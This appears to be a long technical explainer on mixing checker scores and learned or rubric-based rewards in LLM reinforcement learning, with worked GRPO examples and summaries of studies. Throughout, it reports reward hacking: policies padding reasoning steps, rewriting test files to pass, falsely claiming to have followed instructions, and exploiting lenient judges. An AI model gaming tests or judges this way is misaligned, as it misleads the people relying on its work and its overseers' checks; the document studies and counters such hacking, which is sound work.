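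NVIDIA didn't consider the joint stage sufficient. As the number of environments grows, each one supplies fewer prompts to a batch, and its training signal weakens. The stage covers about 15 kinds of task, so an even split of 512 prompts would give each about 34. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialised teachers and added two rounds of on-policy distillation after the joint stage. In these rounds, the student writes answers and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. Prompts are still routed by type, but to teachers instead of scorers. In the public recipe, mathematics and code go to a reasoning teacher and chat goes to a teacher trained with RLHF. Scores rose to 81.7 on IFBench and 88.6 on the olympiad problems.

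The chat teacher trained against a generative judge over several rounds of RLHF. During development, NVIDIA saw larger and more capable policies exploit the reward model increasingly often, especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker than the policy, though it gives no figures for this trend. Gao and colleagues had found little difference between their two policy sizes, but they worked with much smaller models. NVIDIA therefore built the new judge on Ultra so that it would be as large as the policy.

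### Putting two kinds of score on one scale

GRPO lets a developer use a checker's scores and a reward model's in one batch without converting either, but its division by the standard deviation has a cost. Suppose that the judge gives four poems scores of 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0. The mean is 3.0, and the rest follows:

standard deviation = √((0.1² + 0.1² + 0² + 0²) / 4) ≈ 0.071

advantages = +1.41, −1.41, 0, 0

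The four sums, with scores of 1, 0, 1, 0, had advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1. The best poem therefore gets a stronger push than a right answer because of a difference of a tenth of a point. But as a group, the poems don't outweigh the sums, because the division makes the squared advantages in every untied group add up to the number of rollouts, which is four in both cases.

Amplifying a tenth of a point does limited harm if it is random noise, because the errors tend to cancel over many prompts. A consistent bias is more dangerous. Once the policy writes poems of about equal quality, a slight bias toward longer ones may be the largest remaining source of difference between their scores, and the division then amplifies it to full strength in group after group.

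*DeepSeek-V3.2* also uses GRPO but writes the advantage without the division:

advantage = score − group mean

The sums now get advantages of ±0.5 and the poems get +0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, so a small difference in scores has a small effect. Lanchantin and colleagues define the advantage the same way in their GRPO runs.

But the units matter again. On a scale from 0 to 9, like the one Liu, Yu and colleagues used, a judge might give the poems 7, 3, 5 and 5. The advantages would be +2, −2, 0 and 0, and the best poem would get four times the push of a right answer. The judge's scale therefore determines its weight in the run. A rubric score computed as the share of criteria met stays between 0 and 1, so it fits this formula better than an unbounded score from a reward model.

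CGPO has another solution, which Xu and colleagues call calibration. For each prompt, they take a baseline answer, such as the preferred answer in the reward model's training data, and convert the score into an estimated probability of beating it:

calibrated reward = σ(score of the answer − score of the baseline)

If the baseline scores 3.0, the four poems get about 0.525, 0.475, 0.5 and 0.5. After subtracting the mean, the best poem's advantage is 0.025, a twentieth of what a right answer gets without the division. An outlier can't dominate either, since even a raw score of 13 becomes just under 1. The conversion uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so it suits reward models trained on pairs, and it needs a baseline for every prompt. If the reward model assigns a high probability to a wrong preference, the conversion won't correct it.

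DPO uses only the order of two answers, so the DPO runs by Lanchantin and colleagues avoid the problem of rewards in different units. But a poem that wins by 3.1 to 2.9 counts as much as a right answer against a wrong one. Their joint policy still improved on both kinds of task, so ignoring the size of a difference is evidently tolerable in a run of that length. A longer run would give a consistent bias more time to accumulate.

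### When a prompt goes to the wrong scorer

Routing depends on the labels, and an error in either direction can teach the policy something false. The first kind of error sends a prompt with a right answer to a judge. This can easily happen when one label covers a whole dataset. People ask chatbots for calculations and code as well as poems, so a router that sends every WildChat prompt to a reward model will send the calculations and code there too. Xu and colleagues found that reward models sometimes reward wrong solutions, so the policy may learn to make an answer look convincing on questions where a checker could have tested it. This may partly explain why chat-only training lowered mathematics scores in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, but they didn't separate this effect from ordinary forgetting.

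A wrong label can also affect safety. In CGPO, one judge checks general chat for needless refusals, and a separate safety judge handles harmful requests. If the router labels a harmful request as general chat, a proper refusal may earn no reward and a helpful answer may earn a high one.

The opposite error is to use a checker that is too narrow for the prompt. Suppose a problem's reference answer is 0.5 and all four rollouts are right, but the fourth ends in "1/2". A checker that compares text returns 1, 1, 1, 0. The first three rollouts get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, so the largest advantage in the group penalizes a right answer. A perfect checker would have given all four the same reward, and the group would not have changed the policy. Skipping the division by the standard deviation only reduces the penalty to −0.75.

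Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this mistake with Math-Verify, an open-source tool that recognises equivalent forms of an answer. They also removed problems that would have made the checker unreliable: proofs, which have no single answer to match; multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing; and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. This left about 261,000 problems.

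Another remedy is to let a language model judge whether an answer matches the reference. NVIDIA does this for free-form short answers, and its recipe for Ultra's reasoning teacher uses such a judge on every prompt. The judge accepts valid answers that a program would reject, but it is a trained model, so its grade is a learned reward. It is much less likely to err than a model that judges poems, because it has a reference answer to compare against. Still, a developer who counts these prompts as verifiable will underestimate how much of the run depends on learned rewards.

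Some prompts need both a checker and a judge. If a prompt asks the model to solve an equation and explain the solution to a ten-year-old, a checker can test the answer but would ignore the explanation, while a judge can assess the explanation but might overlook a wrong answer.

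## Scoring the same answer with a checker and a reward model

A composite reward combines the checker's and the reward model's scores for each rollout into one number. Suppose the policy is prompted to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and explain the solution to a ten-year-old, and it writes four answers. The first is right and clear, and the second is right but terse. The third tells a charming story about sharing sweets but concludes that x is 7. The fourth is wrong and muddled. The checker scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. A reward model with a scale from 0 to 1 scores them 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, so the third answer gets the highest score even though it is wrong.

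### Sums, gates and bands

The simplest composite is a weighted sum, where w is the checker's weight:

reward = w × checker + (1 − w) × learned score

A product uses the checker as a gate, so a wrong answer earns nothing however well it reads:

reward = checker × learned score

A gated bonus also pays for correctness itself:

reward = checker + checker × learned score

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, confine the learned scores to two narrow bands, one around 0 for wrong answers and one around 1 for right answers. They call this stratified normalisation, and it is the core of their method, HERO:

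reward if wrong = −α + 2α × p

reward if right = 1 − β + 2β × p

Here p is an answer's position among the answers that got the same verdict from the checker, from 0 for the lowest learned score to 1 for the highest. The bands are 2α and 2β wide and don't overlap if α + β < 1.

The table scores the four answers by each formula, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Answer | Checker | Reward model | Sum, w = 0.5 | Product | Gated bonus | Bands, α = β = 0.05 |
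| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, clear | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 (+1.18) | 0.70 (+1.57) | 1.70 (+1.24) | 1.05 (+1.09) |
| Right, terse | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 (+0.51) | 0.30 (+0.17) | 1.30 (+0.72) | 0.95 (+0.90) |
| Wrong, charming | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 (−0.17) | 0 (−0.87) | 0 (−0.98) | 0.05 (−0.90) |
| Wrong, muddled | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 (−1.52) | 0 (−0.87) | 0 (−0.98) | −0.05 (−1.09) |

Training on the sum makes the charming wrong answer only slightly less likely. If the checker's weight falls to 0.3, that answer outscores the terse right one, 0.63 to 0.51, and its advantage becomes +0.49, so the update makes it more likely. A weight of at least 0.5 keeps every right answer level with or above every wrong one, as long as learned scores stay between 0 and 1. But a wrong answer can still score above the average. If a second muddled wrong answer replaced the terse right one, the charming answer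 would get an advantage of +0.30 even with equal weights.

A product rules this out but can penalize right answers. Suppose three of four answers are right, with learned scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The product gives the terse right answer, which scored 0.3, an advantage of −0.58. The gated bonus and the bands both keep its reward above the group's average.

### When a reward model made the policy worse

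Developers first tried adding the checker's reward to the reward model's score. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen2 model on mathematics with PPO. They gave a reward of 5 for a correct final answer and added a learned score with a weight of 1. The learned score came from either an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer is right, or a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning.

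The policy solved 24.9% of MATH benchmark problems before RL and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. Adding the outcome model did not change the score, probably because that model only estimated what the checker already measured. Adding the process model cut the score to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

This happened because the process model gave nearly every step a positive score and the policy received the sum. Six needless steps at 0.9 each earn 5.4, which is more than a right answer earns. The policy learned to repeat correct but useless steps, and later to write steps of a single word or an emoji, with one such answer scoring 146 in total.

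Gao, Xu and colleagues found two ways to stop padding from paying. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and cuts anything above zero down to zero, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r₍K−1₎ = r₁

Everything cancels except the first step's score, so the total can't grow with the number of steps. The last step, K, gets only the correctness reward. With both changes, the policy solved 31.4%, less than one percentage point above its result with the correctness reward alone.

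*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses only the checker when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the process model when every answer is wrong. The process model scores each step by the quality of the steps from there to the end. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 27.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, against 24.8% with GRPO and the checker alone, and 43.6% against 42.0% for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Removing the gate and training the smaller policy on process scores alone lowered its MATH-500 score from 41.6% to 34.0%.

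This gate is often open. Before training, the smaller policy got every answer wrong on 46% of the MATH prompts and 83% of those in a harder collection. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, the figures were still 40% and 78%, so the process model supplies most of the signal on hard problems.

### HERO

Tao and colleagues objected instead that checkers reject too many right answers. They collected 750 answers to problems with awkward answer formats. The strictest checker accepted only 10% of the right answers, and the best one accepted 68% and no wrong ones. A mathematics reward model with a low threshold for acceptance accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. Their method, HERO, therefore uses the checker to assign each answer to a band of scores and the reward model to rank the answers within each band. A right answer that the checker rejects stays in the lower band,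 but the reward model can still rank it first there.

HERO also gives more weight to some prompts than to others:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × σ(k × (s − average s))

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for one prompt, and k sets how sharply the weight changes. With limits of 0.5 and 2, a prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. The paper's appendix gives limits of 0.4 and 3. The idea is that widely spread scores indicate a difficult and informative prompt, but they could equally indicate that the reward model is erratic on that prompt.

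The paper multiplies the reward by this weight. That would have no effect in standard GRPO, which cancels the weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The weight has an effect only if the trainer skips that division or applies the weight to the advantages, as the name "variance-aware advantage reweighting" suggests.

For the main experiment, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or 1,000 of each. The easy-to-check tests were four standard benchmarks. On the two hard-to-check tests, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Before RL, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones.

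| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Both | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Both | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO scored highest in all six rows, but its lead was widest after training on problems that the checker handles well. After training on hard-to-check problems, it was less than three points ahead of the reward model alone. The checker had rejected a sampled solution to each of these problems, so all the answers in many groups probably fell in the lower band, where only the reward model's scores distinguish them.

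Some of these comparisons are weak evidence. The policy trained with only the reward model has the same scores on all four easy benchmarks whether it was trained on hard or mixed problems, which looks like a copying error. On a second model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO again had the highest average in every setting, but after training on easy-to-check problems it led the policy trained with only the checker by just 2.5 points on the easy benchmarks and 2.3 on the hard ones.

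A weighted sum of the two rewards did poorly. With checker weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the policy scored 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the easy tests, so the best sum was about as good as the checker alone. HERO without its prompt weighting reached 60.8, which suggests that the bands account for most of the gain. Even a checker weight of 0.9 may have failed because the reward model's scores were so large. In one run, their average rose from below 5 to above 30. If the sums used raw scores like these, a ten-point lead from the reward model at a weight of 0.1 would add 1.0 to the reward, more than the 0.9 from a correct checker verdict.

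Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference. It raised HERO's easy score to 62.8 and slightly lowered its score on one of the hard tests.

### Products against sums

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, compared a product directly with a sum. They trained a model that answers questions about images, with three main rewards. One was for the right answer. Another was for correctly deciding whether the question needed long reasoning. For the third, Gemini gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether the reasoning was logical, factually grounded and consistent with the answer, and the reward was the average of the three. They multiplied the rewards together and added a small term for format:

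reward = 0.9 × (decision × reasoning × answer) + 0.1 × format

Replacing the product with a plain average lowered the score from 49.4 to 46.1 on MathVision, from 63.8 to 60.7 on LogicVista and from 66.1 to 63.8 on MMMU. The average was slightly worse than training on the answer reward alone, which gave 47.3 on MathVision and 61.4 on LogicVista. With an average, a right answer can make up for bad reasoning, or plausible reasoning for a wrong answer. But Shu and colleagues tested only equal weights, so correctness had a weight of one third. A heavier weight on the answer might have narrowed the gap.

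A product can also protect against a faulty checker. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the checker's score by that of a classifier, which estimates how likely an answer is to come from a set of example answers rather than from the policy. In one task, the policy can pass by rewriting the test file instead of solving the arithmetic problem. A rewritten test gets 1 from the checker and close to 0 from the classifier, so the product is close to 0, while the sum is about 1. With the product, the policy cheated this way in about 1% of its answers, compared with more than 96% when it was trained on the checker alone, even with a KL penalty. The sum did much worse than the product on this task. On a task of repairing buggy programs, where the tests were sound and a small, human-looking edit could pass them, the two formulas performed about equally well.

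If all four answers to a hard prompt are wrong, all four products are zero, so the prompt gives no training signal. *What Broke & Why* recommends a smoother gate for tasks that allow partial credit. The gate multiplies the rewards for good behaviour by c × σ(c), where c is the correctness score, so an answer with half credit keeps 31% of those rewards and one with full credit keeps 73%. Even this gate gives no signal on a task where the policy's score is almost always zero.

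### Normalising each reward before adding

GRPO loses information when it normalises the sum of several rewards. Suppose a group has two answers, scored with two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, the better answer gets the same advantage as it would if they differed by only one point. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group and then adds them, so a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

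A small Qwen2.5 model learned to call software tools from two rewards, one for the right call and one for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the variant in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reached similar accuracy but 0% correct format.

Programs computed all the rewards in these experiments. With a learned reward, separate normalisation can favour a wrong answer. For the four answers about the equation, the checker's separate advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the reward model's are +0.63, −0.63, +1.26 and −1.26. The charming wrong answer's total is +0.26, compared with −0.17 under the ordinary sum, because separate normalisation gives the reward model the same weight as the checker. *APE* (2026), which trains a system to rewrite prompts for image generators,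 already uses GDPO with scores from a vision-language model.

A gate also solves this problem. If wrong answers get a learned score of zero before normalisation, the charming wrong answer ends up with −1.87. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested such a gate on a reward for short answers in mathematics. Lowering that reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was right worked better. With the gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training.

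Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, separate the objectives within the model by giving it one output layer per objective on top of a shared network. Each preference pair trains the shared network and the layer for its own objective by DPO, so the method needs no composite reward. When the model writes an answer, a developer can average the layers with any weights, without retraining. In mathematics, weighting the layers equally left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.5% against 71.1% for the original model, and raised the share of answers that a language-model judge found engaging from 50% to 87%. Ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs matched that accuracy, but the judge found only 72% of its answers engaging.

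### When every answer is right

Suppose all four answers to the equation are right and the reward model scores them 0.72, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71. The checker alone would give them equal rewards and produce no update. In a composite reward, the learned scores break the tie. As with the four poems of nearly equal quality, GRPO turns a difference of 0.02 into advantages of +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so the update is as strong as one from a group split between right and wrong answers.

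Such groups become more common as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 50% of the time, all eight answers in a group are right 0.4% of the time. At 90% the figure is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%. The reward model's influence therefore grows during a composite run even if the developer never changes its weight, and it affects training on these prompts mostly late in the run.

The weight in a sum makes no difference here, because it scales every difference in the group equally and cancels in the division. A product and a gated bonus also reduce to the learned score. HERO's narrow bands don't help either, since the division stretches narrow and wide bands to the same scale. Without the division, the bands do limit the advantages, to ±0.05 in this example, compared with about ±0.5 when the checker splits the group evenly. But an equally weighted sum would give only ±0.005, because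 it doesn't first stretch the tiny difference to fill a whole band, as HERO does. HERO's prompt weighting, if it acts on the advantages, can reduce such a group's effect on training to about half its normal strength.

GDPO offers more control because it applies its weights after normalising each reward. A learned reward with a weight of 0.25 gets advantages of ±0.35 here, compared with ±1 from an evenly split verdict, and rescaling the batch preserves that ratio. Yes-or-no verdicts like those in *SAIL-RL* also help because answers of nearly equal quality often tie and produce no update. Shu and colleagues found that policies trained with these verdicts scored 2 to 4 points higher on three benchmarks than policies trained with continuous scores.

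Agrawal and colleagues switch the process model off when every answer is right, reasoning that the policy has already solved the problem. Tao and colleagues count the extra signal as a benefit, but their results suggest that it improves accuracy only slightly on easy-to-check problems. When they used the reward model only to rank wrong answers, the policy scored 61.4 on the easy-to-check tests, against 62.0 for the full method. The gap was wider on one hard-to-check test of 250 questions, 68.4 against 73.2.

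However, a developer who wants explanations that suit a ten-year-old needs the reward model to choose between correct ones. Switching it off when every answer in a group is correct would give up that goal on the problems the policy has mastered. The checker also limits the harm the reward model can do to accuracy. If the policy starts giving wrong answers in pursuit of a higher learned score, some groups will contain both right and wrong answers, and the checker's score will affect training again. But the checker doesn't penalize a padded or flattering explanation that still ends in x = 5.

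## Generative judges and rubrics used from the first step

DeepSeek trained R1 with reward models only briefly, but hoped that a more robust reward model would make longer training possible. Some researchers think that generative judges with rubrics are robust enough. A scalar reward model often learns superficial patterns from preference pairs, such as length or formatting. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) therefore replaces it with a language model that assesses each answer against written criteria. If learned rewards were added late because reward models were weak, a judge like this should be safe to use from the first step.

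In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to concluding that a verifiable stage followed by a general one is unnecessary, because their rubrics combine criteria checked by a program with criteria scored by a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2's merged stage, which uses a rubric for each general prompt, is consistent with this view.

Rubrics may also help on tasks that a checker can score. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues found that models often reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, sometimes jumping to it without a derivation. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives such a solution full marks, but a rubric can require the missing steps.

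### From verdicts to a reward

Suppose someone has burned a hand on a hot pan and asks what to do. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They word pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earns the credit. A rubric for this question might have five criteria:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Judge's verdict | Credit |
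| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | Essential | 1.0 | Met | 1.0 |
| Names at least two signs that the burn needs a doctor | Important | 0.7 | Not met | 0 |
| Says how to cover the burn | Important | 0.7 | Met | 0.7 |
| Recommends suitable pain relief | Optional | 0.3 | Not met | 0 |
| Does not suggest ice or butter | Pitfall | 0.9 | Met | 0.9 |
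| Total | | 3.6 | | 2.6 |

reward = 2.6 / 3.6 ≈ 0.72

A checker's reward is the special case with one criterion and a program that gives the verdict.

Now suppose the policy adds "See a doctor if you are worried." The sentence lists no warning signs, but a lenient judge marks the second criterion as met, and the reward rises to 3.3 / 3.6, or 0.92. If the other three rollouts in the group stay at 0.72, GRPO gives the new answer an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The policy learns to add this sentence to its answers, though it gives the reader almost no information.

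Even with a perfectly accurate judge, the policy could also exploit gaps in the rubric. It could recommend a suitable painkiller, which raises the original reward to 0.81, and add three paragraphs of padding and a false claim that small burns never scar. No criterion covers padding or scars, so the reward rises even though the answer gets worse.

### Tests in favour of rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and in the best version it read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10 instead of a verdict on each criterion. The main baseline used the same judge without a rubric.

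The best rubric policy beat this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians' rubrics grade, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
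| --- | --- |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by humans | 34.8% |

A reference answer added 7.8 points, a rubric written without one added 8.1, and a rubric written from a reference added 12.0. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge information about what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also provides.

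HealthBench is a poor test for judge exploitation here. It grades by rubric, and in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so an exploit that raised the training reward could also have raised the test score. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because that benchmark is scored against an answer key.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2025), from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, extended the approach to creative work. Training with thousands of rubrics improved the model's creativity and writing without weakening its reasoning.

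Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined a rubric with two other scores. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model wrote programs to test explicit constraints such as a word limit. During training, a Qwen model judged each answer against the rubric and also gave it an overall score:

reward = (rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

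If the person with the burn had also asked for fewer than 100 words and no headings, and the answer met only one of these constraints, its code score would be 0.5. With a rubric score of 0.72, an overall score of 0.8 and α = 1, the reward would be 0.67. Weng and colleagues lowered α steadily during RL, so the overall score, the least explicit of the three, had the most weight early on. R1 did the opposite with the riskiest signal, adding its preference rewards at the end.

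Training four policies for about 800 steps on 13,000 prompts raised their average scores over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Qwen3-4B gained most on a creative-writing benchmark, rising from 59.4 to 79.8. Language models grade that benchmark, so part of the gain may come from learning what such judges score highly. On IFEval and IFBench, which are graded by programs, the same policy gained 3.1 and 6.5 points. These gains are measured against each policy before RL, so they show that the combined reward works, but not that it works better than a reward model.

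Yu and colleagues at Huawei compared rubrics with a checker on questions about images. A program or a judge scores each criterion in their rubrics. For a criterion such as "states that the clock shows 10:15", a language model extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The language model can't see the target, so it can't copy it. A judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for criteria that no program can test. Failing an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, like the gates some developers use in composite rewards.

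The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B for 1,000 steps on each of three datasets, without a KL penalty. Before RL, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Training with the checker alone raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and training with rubrics raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. On many benchmarks, the checker-only policy levelled off or declined, while the rubric policy held its score for longer. This is evidence against the idea that a learned reward always shortens the useful part of a run. However, the reported scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. The benchmarks also mostly test mathematics, counting and reading documents, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended answers, where there is the least to base a rubric on.

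### Grading the judge's verdicts

Gunjal and two of her co-authors later contributed to a much stricter test, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each domain it used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

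Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. In the burn example, suppose the judge newly credits the doctor criterion, with a weight of 0.7, and the pain-relief criterion, with a weight of 0.3, and the panel rejects only the first:

exploitation rate = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 70%

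With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Exploitation can't fully explain the high starting rates, because the weak judge was already wrong about many new credits at the first checkpoint, before the policy had much time to learn its errors. The rise of 12 to 26 points is better evidence of exploitation. The strong judge's flat rate looks more like ordinary error than exploitation. Some of the rejections may even be the panel's mistakes, since GPT-OSS-120B matched the verdicts of medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did on a separate set of answers.

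HealthBench scores support the difference between the judges. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The weak judge still produced a net improvement on this benchmark, but the policy lost about a fifth of its initial gain after step 200.

To find out which errors the policies exploited, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

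- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as one warning sign where the rubric asked for two.
- In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated. An answer that says only "protect the burn" might get credit for saying how to cover it.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Larger policies also had the problem. With the weak judge in medicine, the rate for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters started near the same 39% and rose by about 25 points, although their answers were better overall.

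All of these methods use models to grade other models, so nobody knows the judge's true errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) address this by adding known biases to a judge. They can then identify when a policy starts to exploit a bias and test whether a monitoring agent detects the exploitation in the training logs.

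### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues next asked the panel to compare answers from before and after RL in the medical run with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Before RL | After RL |
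| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The drop in factual correctness is harder to excuse than the drop in conciseness, since some readers want a long answer to a medical question.

The likely cause is the content of the rubrics. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose. It is easy to list facts that an answer should contain, but hard to foresee every way it could mislead. The researchers present this link as a correlation, because they didn't train a policy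 on rebalanced rubrics.

A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. Compared with the weak judge, it more than halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut the fall in science from 1.65 points to 0.31. Even in that best case, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting point when the graders had no rubric.

Rubrics don't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on 402 instruction-following prompts with expert-curated criteria. The average score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the answers became 33% shorter. Instructions often limit what to write, so their criteria may leave less room for padding than a list of medical facts. But the validation prompts were also used to choose the checkpoint, and nobody compared the answers without a rubric, so the higher score doesn't prove the answers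 improved.

Developers have several ways to repair a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies wrote long self-evaluations to fool the judge, and the researchers proposed criteria that penalize such tricks. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for finding and repairing defects before RL begins. Yang and colleagues, who saw a policy exploit its rubric judge on medical prompts, randomly drop some of the criteria at every step. If the criterion that rewards recommending a doctor is dropped, the sentence "See a doctor if you are worried" earns nothing at that step. However, dropping criteria can't penalize padding if none of the criteria mentioned it.

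### Judges that run programs

A judge that only reads an answer can't reliably check a word limit or count letters, but one with a Python interpreter can write and run a short program to do it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give the example of a prompt that asks for at least 15 uses of the letter p. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. Their judge counted with a program and chose the right answer in all six attempts, while a judge that only read the answers chose the wrong one every time.

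They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against several judges with GRPO. The policy trained against Rubric-ARM, a judge that compares answers only by reading them, learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. Of its 541 answers to IFEval prompts, 56 ended with an explicit claim of this kind, compared with 1 before training. Its strict IFEval score fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, while its score on Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, rose from 52.9 to 62.0. Most of the Arena-Hard gain disappeared after a correction for style. The two policies trained against the judges with a Python interpreter each made at most two such claims and scored 76.0% on IFEval.

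The judges differed in more than their use of tools, so this result is weaker evidence for tools than it looks. Liu and Wang's judge scored each answer separately and used rubrics written from the instruction alone, whereas Rubric-ARM compared answers in pairs. Rubric-RM, another pairwise judge without tools, produced a policy that explicitly claimed compliance only once and scored 75.0% on IFEval, so a judge can avoid this exploit without tools. Rubric-RM was also less accurate than Rubric-ARM on preference benchmarks, another case in which test accuracy failed to predict the better policy.

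Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of checking programs more cleanly. They wrote 1,000 bad answers and recorded how often their own judge gave undeserved credit. For answers designed to fool the judge, the rate was 18.0% with the programs and 21.2% without them. For answers that reasoned about the question but never gave a final answer, it was 11.5% with the programs and 15.1% without them. On ordinary answers, the judge was about 95% accurate with or without the programs, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the benefit.

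The programs can still pass answers they should reject, because a language model extracts the values they check. On answers designed to fool the judge, criteria with a final program check had a false-positive rate of 21.4%, compared with 13.7% for criteria that the model judged directly. The program compares the extracted value with the target exactly, but this can't catch the error when the extractor returns the right value for an answer that never gave it.

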